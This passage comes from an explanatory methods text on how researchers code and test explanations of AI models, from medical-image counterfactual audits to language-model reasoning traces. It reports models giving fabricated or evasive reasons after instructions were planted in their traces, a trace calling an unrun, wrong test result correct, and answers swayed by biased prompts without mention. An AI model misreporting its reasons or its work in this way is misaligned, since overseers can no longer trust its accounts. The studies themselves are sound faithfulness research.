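Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most common difference for all five programs and appeared in most pairs. Dermatologists also associate darker pigmentation with melanoma. Other codes, such as hair, brown spots and pinker skin around the lesion, were more worrying. For one program, 42% of pairs differed in pinkness.

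Colour is easy to edit, so the researchers could test the pinkness code directly. They shifted the colours of 20,260 photographs and ran the programs again. Making the images pinker lowered the scores from a program called DeepDerm and raised those from Scanoma, one of the apps, as expected from the coded pairs. They could not test most of the other attributes this way, because existing tools could not change one without changing others.

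The frequency of a code may be misleading even if the code passes such a test. DeGrave and colleagues note that the count depends on how many photographs an attribute applies to, how easily people notice it, and what the generator tends to change. People may never code a faint change, even if it changes the score a lot.

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) separate the changes before experts see them. Their method, StylEx, uses a generator with many internal settings, each of which tends to control one aspect of the image. StylEx moves each setting up and down, measures the effect on the classifier, and keeps the settings with the largest effects. They applied it to eight tasks on chest X-rays and two kinds of eye photograph.

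A panel then named each attribute in its own words and discussed why it might help the classifier. The panel included engineers, social scientists and either an ophthalmologist, for eye images, or a radiologist, for chest images. The members worked towards a consensus, so there are no separate codes to compare for agreement.

Some tasks served as positive controls, because experts already knew what the classifier should use. For cataracts, StylEx found the white spokes that doctors look for in the lens. For low haemoglobin, the attributes it found included thicker eyeliner. This attribute was also associated with a higher predicted chance that the patient was female, and low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age. The panel therefore suspected that the classifier had learned a sign of the patient's sex.

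Isolating an attribute did not always make clear what to call it. The preprint by Lang and colleagues calls one chest X-ray attribute underexposure in the abstract but overexposure in the results, where it reports that the images became darker. The experts could also see some attributes that they could not describe.

A checklist avoids some of these naming problems. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) presents MoPaDi, a tool that alters microscope images of tissue in small steps. Three pathologists looked at series of four or five images and ticked which features on a list they saw in the first and last images. They reviewed 52 series for a classifier that detects microsatellite instability, a genetic marker in bowel cancer, and 32 for one that distinguishes two types of lung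 cancer. A trainee joined them for 30 series comparing normal and cancerous bowel tissue. For breast and liver cancer, two raters described the changes in 16 examples per classifier without a checklist.

The checklist let the researchers calculate kappa for each feature. The frequencies they report should be read more cautiously, because they counted a feature as present if at least one rater ticked it. If each of three raters wrongly ticks a feature on 10% of images, and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will wrongly tick it on about 27% of images.

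When MoPaDi altered bowel images to look more like microsatellite instability, the pathologists saw glands disappear and mucus increase, which fits what is known about these tumours. The colours also changed, and laboratories stain tissue differently, so Žigutytė and colleagues made hybrid images that combined the tissue structure of one image with the stain of the other. The altered images raised the classifier's logit by a median of 8.9, of which structure accounted for about 7.4 and stain for about 1.1, although the method separates the two only approximately. Someone who had coded only "colour changed" could easily have attributed the increase to the stain.

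### Changes that the classifier ignores

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that using a generator means explaining one black box with another. Suppose a generator has learned from its training data that tumour scans usually have both a shadow and a printed label. To turn a healthy scan into one that the program scores highly, it adds both. Coders will then write "label added" for many pairs, even if the program responds only to the shadow.

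DeGrave and colleagues found this weakness in the technique they started from. It trained the generator to imitate real images that had received the desired prediction, so copying any typical detail helped, whether or not the classifier used it. Their version requires only that the result look like some real image, so training does less to encourage details that do not change the score.

A generator can also leave out changes that matter. Some of MoPaDi's lung images still had features of the original cancer after the classifier had switched its prediction to the other type. Žigutytė and colleagues suggest that the classifier may prioritize other features. The generator may also have been bad at removing the features that remained, and the images alone do not show which explanation is right.

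Kelly and colleagues don't use a generator. Given a scan that the classifier labels healthy, their program finds a similar scan labelled diseased and identifies a small set of pixels sufficient for that label. It then moves the values in one region of the healthy scan towards the values of those pixels until the label changes. The result may not look like a real disease. They argue that this doesn't matter when auditing the classifier, and they are right if we want to know what can change the label. It matters more if we want to know how the classifier handles ordinary scans, because an unrealistic patch may affect it in a way that no real scan would.

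With either method, the radiologist can undo the coded changes one at a time. If the score stays high after they erase the added label but falls after they erase the shadow, the label was probably incidental.

### A melanoma audit with known answers

In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026; not the team that renamed variables) tested a counterfactual audit on classifiers whose targets they knew. Their generator, a diffusion model, turns random noise into an image step by step. It has seven "knobs", one for each feature on a checklist that dermatologists use for melanoma, such as pigmentation or a blue-whitish veil. The audit turns one knob from 0 to 1, keeps the other six and the starting noise the same, and records how much the classifier's logit changes. It does this from four starting points.

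The generator needed a colour correction before it was usable. At first, about 80% of test images had colours outside the range that covers 99% of real images, and the correction reduced this to between 7% and 13%. Changing only the colour could move a melanoma classifier's logit by 0.84 to 2.49 on average, so uncorrected colours might have produced effects unrelated to the knobs.

A second network, trained on expert labels, then measured what each knob changed. Four of the seven knobs raised their own feature more than any other knob did: pigment network, vascular structures (blood vessels), pigmentation and regression structures (areas where the lesion has faded). But these knobs also changed other features. The pigmentation knob raised the veil by 7.2 standard deviations and pigmentation by only 3.2. An effect in this audit can therefore be attributed only to the combination of features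 a knob changes.

**The failed rule.** Before the first run, the researchers wrote a rule in code for deciding whether the audit was valid. They trained positive controls to detect one feature each, pigmentation or the veil. For each control, the knob for its feature had to have the largest positive and significant effect in at least three of the four starting points. They also trained a negative control on shuffled melanoma labels, and its largest effect had to be less than a quarter of the median for the real melanoma classifiers.

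The pigmentation control passed from all four starting points. The negative control also passed easily; its largest effect was 0.091, against a median of 3.99. The veil control failed from all four starting points, so the audit was not valid under its own rule.

The fault was in the control classifier. The researchers had trained it to separate the quarter of images with the highest veil values from the quarter with the lowest, but almost no image has a veil (only 41 of 33,126 had a value of 0.5 or more). The two groups differed by 0.33 standard deviations in the veil and by 1.22 in vascular structures, so the classifier could separate them more easily by blood vessels than by the veil. This is consistent with the audit, in which the vascular and pigmentation knobs each raised the logit by 4.9 and the veil knob raised it by 1.2.

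To answer the objection that they could have explained away a failure, the researchers built better controls and set the new rule before testing them. For these matched controls, they paired training images that differed strongly in one feature, by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations, but by no more than 0.158 in any other. They trained four classifiers for each of the four features whose knobs had passed the check, and the audit recovered the target feature of all 16.

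TCAV, the method that tests named concepts, recovered only 11 of the 16, partly because it counts the images on which a small step towards a concept raises the output. In two of the network types, only averaging and a linear layer followed the layer tested, so that step had the same effect on every image, and every TCAV score was exactly 0 or 1. TCAV had passed the faulty veil control, which had rejected an audit that may have been right. TCAV's example images came from the same veil labels as the control, so they had the same unwanted differences in blood vessels.

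The score of 16 out of 16 is weaker evidence than 16 independent successes would be, because the four classifiers for each feature learned from the same pairs. Counting each feature once gives four successes out of four, with a 95% interval for the success rate of 51% to 100%. The labels for these controls also came from the network that had supplied the generator's training labels, so the labels and the generator could share that network's errors. When the researchers repeated the test with labels from their second network, the audit recovered all 12 targets for three features. Regression structures had too few pairs to test.

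The team later trained 17 more classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels, making 18 whose training labels carried no real information about melanoma. The audit still found a positive, statistically significant effect in 13% of all combinations of knob and starting point across these classifiers. Under the rule for positive controls, four of the 18 would have passed as pigmentation detectors and one as a pigment-network detector.

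These effects could arise because a classifier trained on shuffled labels still gives every image a score. If a knob darkens dozens of images, all the scores may shift slightly in the same direction. The significance test counted each generated image as separate evidence, so even a tiny shift could be statistically significant. Showing that training on melanoma made a difference would require comparing classifiers.

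The extra classifiers also showed that the original negative control had passed only because its logits hardly varied on any images, which kept all its effects small. After the researchers divided each classifier's effects by the spread of its logits, the control's largest effect rose from 2% to 47% of the melanoma median, well over the 25% limit.

The pigmentation knob's effect on the melanoma classifiers held up fairly well. It raised the logit in all 15 classifiers trained on one image collection, by 3.12 on average, and in all six trained on another. Relative to the spread of the logits, the average effect was 1.01 in the first six classifiers, compared with 0.23 in classifiers trained on shuffled labels. The regression knob also had a clear effect on the first collection, but that effect mostly disappeared on the second.

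The vascular knob raised the logit of the first six melanoma classifiers by only 0.29 on average, even though vascular structures were the strongest predictor of the classifiers' output on real images. A later, exploratory analysis estimated that the vascular change itself raised the logit by 0.40 to 1.25, while other changes made by the same knob lowered it by 0.12 to 0.77. These other changes may therefore have hidden a real dependence on vascular structures.

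The audit has other weaknesses. The melanoma classifiers scored a generated melanoma higher than a generated benign lesion only 63% to 68% of the time, so the generated images differ from real ones in ways that affect the classifiers' scores. Rahman, Islam and colleagues did not ask dermatologists to judge the generated images. The knobs had names from the start, and experts might have described the changes differently.

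### Words that activate "reasoning" features

Researchers can test codes for what happens inside a language model in the same way. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied features that a type of program called a sparse autoencoder had extracted from language models. Earlier studies had labelled a feature as "reasoning" if it was much more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. But such solutions also tend to contain certain words, such as "wait" and "let". If a feature tracks reasoning, inserting a few of these words into ordinary text should not activate it.

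The researchers took the 100 features with the largest difference in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they found the words that activated it most and inserted a few of those words into web text. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the features became more active.

That range includes increases as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the 14 combinations that the paper reports in most detail, 23% to 66% of features had a large increase (at least 0.8 standard deviations). The researchers tried several ways of inserting words and kept the strongest result for each feature, which made them more likely to find a response. They compared each altered text with the original. Inserting random words as well would show how much of the response came from the disruption alone.

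They then tested 248 of the features that had not responded. A language model generated a hypothesis about what each feature detected, wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and reworded real solutions so that they would not activate it. It had up to ten rounds to find three examples of each kind. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

After the melanoma audit, we should ask whether any feature could have passed this test. A positive control would be a feature that researchers know tracks reasoning, but it is hard to say where they would find one. Without one, zero out of 248 could mean that no feature tracks reasoning or that the test is too strict. Ma and colleagues also allow that reasoning may be spread over many features. Their result does support the narrower conclusion that a feature's higher activity on reasoning text is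 not enough to justify the code "reasoning".

### An order of work

These studies support working in a fixed order: code, predict, intervene, and compare with controls. The radiologist could apply it to the scanner label as follows:

1. **Code.** Turn "highlights the scanner label" into a claim with a direction, such as "the label raises the tumour score".
2. **Predict.** Before editing anything, write down what should happen and what would count as failure. Covering the label should lower the score, and by more on the 31 coded scans than on other scans with a label. If it lowers the score equally on both, the label may matter, but the heatmaps did not show where.
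3. **Intervene.** Cover the label on scans that have one and paste it onto scans that don't, keeping everything else the same.
4. **Compare with controls.** Cover a patch of the same size elsewhere. Run the same test on a program trained to detect the label, using scans that match in other respects, and on several programs trained on shuffled diagnoses.

The fall in the score should be clearly larger than in the shuffled-label programs, relative to how much each program's scores usually vary. The other comparisons help to interpret the result:

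| Covering the label | Covering another patch | Label detector | What the radiologist can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score falls | No change | Responds | The tumour score depends on the label in these scans. |
| Score falls | Score falls as much | Responds | The program may be reacting to any covered patch. |
| No change | No change | Responds | This edit has no large effect, but there may be a backup cue. |
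| No change | No change | Does not respond | The test does not work, so the result is no evidence about the tumour program. |

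## Coding the written reasoning of language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace, can run to thousands of words, and researchers code it much as they code heatmaps.

Written reasoning is easier to code than saliency maps. Coders can use its sentences as units, and its content is already in words, so they don't have to decide what a red patch stands for. No baseline, threshold or colour scale affects what they see. Suppose the radiologist's tumour program were a language model that wrote "The shadow has an irregular edge, which suggests a tumour". Two coders would probably both label this "cites the edge of the shadow".

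The sentence gives a plausible reason, but it is faithful only if the edge affected the output. The scanner label may still have decided the answer. A model writes its trace word by word, like any other text, and this process does not guarantee that the trace describes the calculation behind the answer. However, the model can draw on the trace when it writes the answer, so its words may affect the answer directly.

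### Fifteen codes for programming

*A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (Halim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,150 reasoning traces from five open models on 230 Python tasks. Two programmers separately read 725 of the traces and gave short labels to sentences, paragraphs or longer passages. They grouped similar labels into "reasoning actions", such as recognising an ambiguity in the task, comparing solutions, or creating a unit test (a small check that code gives the right output).

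The same two people then coded the other 425 traces separately, with a kappa of 0.71. They marked traces that fit no existing code as "pending", and these led to a 15th code, "style check". A full count of style checks would also require rechecking the first 725 traces, but the paper describes reassigning only the pending ones. The kappa measures agreement between the two people who built the list of codes, so it does not show that a newcomer would apply the codes in the same way.

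A trace can also describe things that did not happen. One model wrote a function that converts file sizes to bytes, then wrote out a test of it in the trace, using 1.5 gigabytes. The trace gave the result as 1,990,659,072 and described it as correct, but the right figure is 1,610,612,736. The model had not run the code. It had only written out a test and a verdict, and "unit test creation" can refer only to this kind of writing in a trace. Another model's trace described its code as "the best I can do under time constraints", although the prompt set no time limit.

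Of the 15 codes, unit test creation had the strongest correlation with correct solutions, though it was weak. Halim and colleagues suggest that writing tests helps models check their logic. But models wrote tests in 40% of traces for self-contained tasks and in fewer than 11% of traces for those that rely heavily on other code. They also solved the self-contained tasks much more often, so task difficulty may explain both the tests and the correct solutions.

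When the researchers told the five models to write tests first, each solved between one and five more tasks out of 230, which could easily be chance. Turning off written reasoning in three of the models changed the share of solved tasks by at most 3.5 percentage points, and the smallest model did better without it. How often a code appears in these traces is therefore weak evidence about what makes a model succeed.

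### Separate traces for each stage

Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, separated the stages of coding more strictly. They collected traces from four models that were either writing new functions or repairing bugs. They split the traces at blank lines, divided very long passages further, and gave each segment one of six codes, without knowing whether the trace had led to a correct solution. Each stage used different traces:

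| Stage | Traces | Segments | Coders | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop the codebook | 48 | 2,290 | Three at first, then two | Not reported |
| Check agreement | 8 | 92 | Three | Fleiss' kappa 0.79 |
| Apply the codebook | 104 | 3,943 | Two | Cohen's kappa 0.57 |

(Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for three or more coders.)

Kappa was 0.79 in the check on eight traces but 0.57 in the main sample, which shows the danger of relying on a small check. The eight traces may have been easier to code, since they had about 12 segments each, compared with 38 in the main sample. The two kappas also use different formulas and numbers of coders. But if the researchers had measured agreement only on the eight traces, readers would not have known that the coders disagreed on 1,240 of the 3,943 segments in the main sample. A third coder also labelled those 1,240 segments, and the three coders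 then settled the final codes by discussion.

"Verification" made up 34.3% of segments when models wrote new functions but only 4.8% when they repaired bugs. The most common code in bug repair was "diagnosis and localization", at 46.1%. To limit the work, the researchers had left out traces longer than 3,000 tokens. One model's median trace was longer than that on two of the three benchmarks, so the results for that model cover only its shorter traces.

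Huang and colleagues state that a segment coded "verification" contains text that checks a solution, but that this does not show the model carried out the check internally.

They also tested how much of each trace a model needs. They cut stored traces short and had one model, with its own reasoning turned off, write a solution from what remained. Keeping only the first half caused no statistically significant drop in correct solutions, although accuracy was slightly lower in ten of twelve comparisons. The largest drop was from 79.3% to 76.2%.

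If removing half of a trace has so little effect, counting all segments equally cannot show which ones the answer depended on. Researchers could test whether verification matters by removing the verification segments and comparing the effect with that of removing the same amount of other text.

### Disagreement about the style of reasoning

Coders can disagree badly about a text when a code asks for an overall judgement. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether one statement follows from another, including cases where formal logic and everyday judgement differ. For example, in standard formal logic, "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle" implies that you ought to recycle it or burn it at home, but most people would reject that inference.

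Two people coded 34 traces from a reasoning model and 34 from a related model that had no reasoning training but was asked to think step by step. They labelled each trace "formal", "everyday", "mixed" or "undetermined". Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.29 for the reasoning model and 0.15 for the other, and most of the disagreements were between "formal" and "mixed".

Coders can disagree even when a trace is easy to follow, as they did in the recycling example. The model mentioned the logical rule that P implies "P or Q", but it rejected the conclusion, partly because burning plastic is harmful. One coder labelled the trace "everyday" and the other "mixed".

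The coders had also answered three yes/no questions about each trace: whether it contained explicitly logical language, explicitly everyday language, or explicit uncertainty. Ozeki and colleagues used a fixed rule to rebuild the labels from these answers. For example, the rule always labelled a trace with both logical and everyday language "conflict". Kappa rose from 0.29 to 0.48 for the reasoning model, but only from 0.15 to 0.19 for the other model.

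The coders had not discussed or recoded anything. The only change was that the rule, rather than each coder, determined how to weigh the different signals. The researchers conclude that the coders mostly noticed the same signals in the reasoning model's traces but combined them differently, whereas the other model's traces were more ambiguous. This interpretation is reasonable, but with 34 traces the 95% interval for each kappa probably extends about 0.25 either way.

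The new labels record only which kinds of language appear in a trace. A trace can contain "if P then Q" even if formal logic played no part in the answer.

### Asking a model for its reasons

Coders can ask a language model why it gave an answer, which they can't do with a heatmap. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations on answers whose cause they had planted.

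The researchers wrote 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The models nearly always included one particular item in each list, such as Einstein among the scientists. The researchers then inserted a short passage into the model's trace, as though the model had written it, with an instruction to leave that item out and a reason for doing so. Some reasons were "extreme" and expressed hatred of humans, while others were "plausible", for example that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name.

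Three models answered each request 100 times without an insertion and 100 times with each kind of reason, giving 45,000 answers. After the 30,000 answers with an insertion, the researchers asked why the item was missing. They counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. Without an insertion, all three models included the item more than 99% of the time. The table shows what happened with one:

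| Model | Inserted reason | Answers that still included the item | Replies that disclosed the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The inserted words clearly changed the answers. This is good news for people who code traces, because it means the content of a trace can influence the output. But the inserted words were a direct order to leave something out, and the sentences a model writes unprompted may have less influence.

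The explanations are much less reliable. Models often gave a reason other than the inserted one, such as a focus on scientists whose main work came later in the century. Two coders who saw only that explanation would probably both write "preferred later work" and be wrong about the cause.

Three coders in this study sorted 500 of the explanations into "disclosure", "fabricated" and "evasive", with high agreement (kappa = 0.87). They could recognise a fabricated explanation by comparing it with the inserted reason. Someone coding explanations from a model in ordinary use has no such record of the real cause.

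Some of the disclosure rates may be too low. The 30,000 follow-up questions seem to include cases where the item was still on the list, so there was no omission to explain. If none of the replies in those cases counted as disclosure, DeepSeek-R1 would have disclosed plausible reasons for about 63% of its actual omissions, not 35.3%. Its rate for extreme reasons would rise only from 5.1% to about 7%.

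The paper prints two conversations in which the model was first told that its trace was private, which may have encouraged it to hide the reason. In one, the trace just before the explanation contained the words "I can't reveal that irrational bias", so someone coding it would have caught the omission. In the other, the trace described leaving Einstein out as deliberately provocative, which a coder could easily have believed.

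Traces can also omit factors that influenced a model's answer. Hao and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that biased prompts led models to change their answers without mentioning the bias in their written reasoning.

### Language models as coders

Coding long traces by hand is slow, so it is tempting to give some of the work to another language model. Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis*, describe one way to divide it. Their example uses interviews, but the same steps could apply to traces:

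1. Researchers read the material themselves.
2. The model proposes codes for each excerpt and justifies them.
3. Researchers check every code against its excerpt. They merge duplicates and reword or discard poor codes.
4. The model groups the approved codes into themes.
5. Researchers check the themes.
6. The model suggests which similar codes within a theme to merge.
7. Researchers review the result before writing it up.

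In the example, an engineer said of someone at work, "She had false empathy, it wasn't genuine". GPT-4 proposed two codes, "recognition of false empathy" and "observation of inauthentic managerial behavior". Someone checking these codes has to notice that they overlap heavily and that the second assumes the woman was a manager, which the quotation alone does not show.

Researchers who check the codes a model proposes can remove bad ones, but they are less likely to notice a pattern that the model didn't code. Reading the material first helps because it gives them their own ideas to compare with the model's codes.

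Ornelas and colleagues discussed this approach with 25 software engineering researchers at a workshop. The participants expected it to save time but worried about bias, lost context and results that are hard to reproduce as models change. The workshop collected opinions and did not measure how accurate the model's codes were.

### Workflow concordance

In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) coded 204 reasoning traces from ten models. The models had read private Instagram messages donated by 80 teenagers and used them to predict the teenagers' answers to questionnaires on topics such as social support and sleep. The researchers coded each sentence of a trace, noting for example whether it quoted a message, interpreted one, or inferred what the teenager felt.

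Two people separately coded 40 traces containing 6,658 sentences, with a kappa of 0.865 for the main codes. GPT-5.6 Sol then coded the other 164 traces, using three examples that the two people had agreed on. A person checked every code and corrected any errors. The kappa between the model's codes and the corrected codes was 0.91, which Ding and colleagues call "workflow concordance".

The term fits because the figure measures how much of the model's coding the person kept after checking it. It does not measure independent agreement, because the person saw each proposed code before deciding whether to change it, and approving every code without reading it would give a kappa of 1.

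If the model codes 80% of sentences correctly, a checker who catches every mistake changes 20% of the codes, so the original and checked codes match on 80% of sentences. A checker who catches only half the mistakes changes 10%, so the codes match on 90%, but a tenth of the final codes are still wrong. Worse checking therefore produces higher concordance. This is a practical concern because the other 164 traces would contain about 27,000 sentences if their average length matched that of the first 40.

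The agreement score of 0.865 shows that two people could apply the codebook consistently, but not that the model could. To test the model, someone would have to code a random sample of the 164 traces without seeing the model's codes. Comparing this person's codes with the model's would measure how well the model agrees with an independent coder, and comparing them with the corrected codes would help show how many mistakes the checker missed. Researchers could also slip deliberately wrong codes into the model's output, as was done with the dummy heatmaps, and count how many the checker catches.

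A language model also classified all 30,000 explanations in the Einstein study, and its validation was closer to an independent test. It matched the majority label of the three human coders on 93.6% of the 500 explanations. But only about a quarter of the 30,000 explanations disclosed the inserted reason, so a model that always answered "fabricated" might have matched the coders up to three quarters of the time. Agreement for each category would be more informative. The model and the human coders also need the same definitions, since a difference in instructions greatly changed the failure counts in Beesetty's mathematics study.

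Even accurate codes would describe only what is written in the traces. In the traces about social support, messages offering emotional support made up 32.1% of the evidence cited. The models often treated such messages as evidence that the teenagers felt supported, even when the teenagers' questionnaire answers indicated otherwise. To find out whether these messages determined a prediction, researchers would have to remove them and run the model again.
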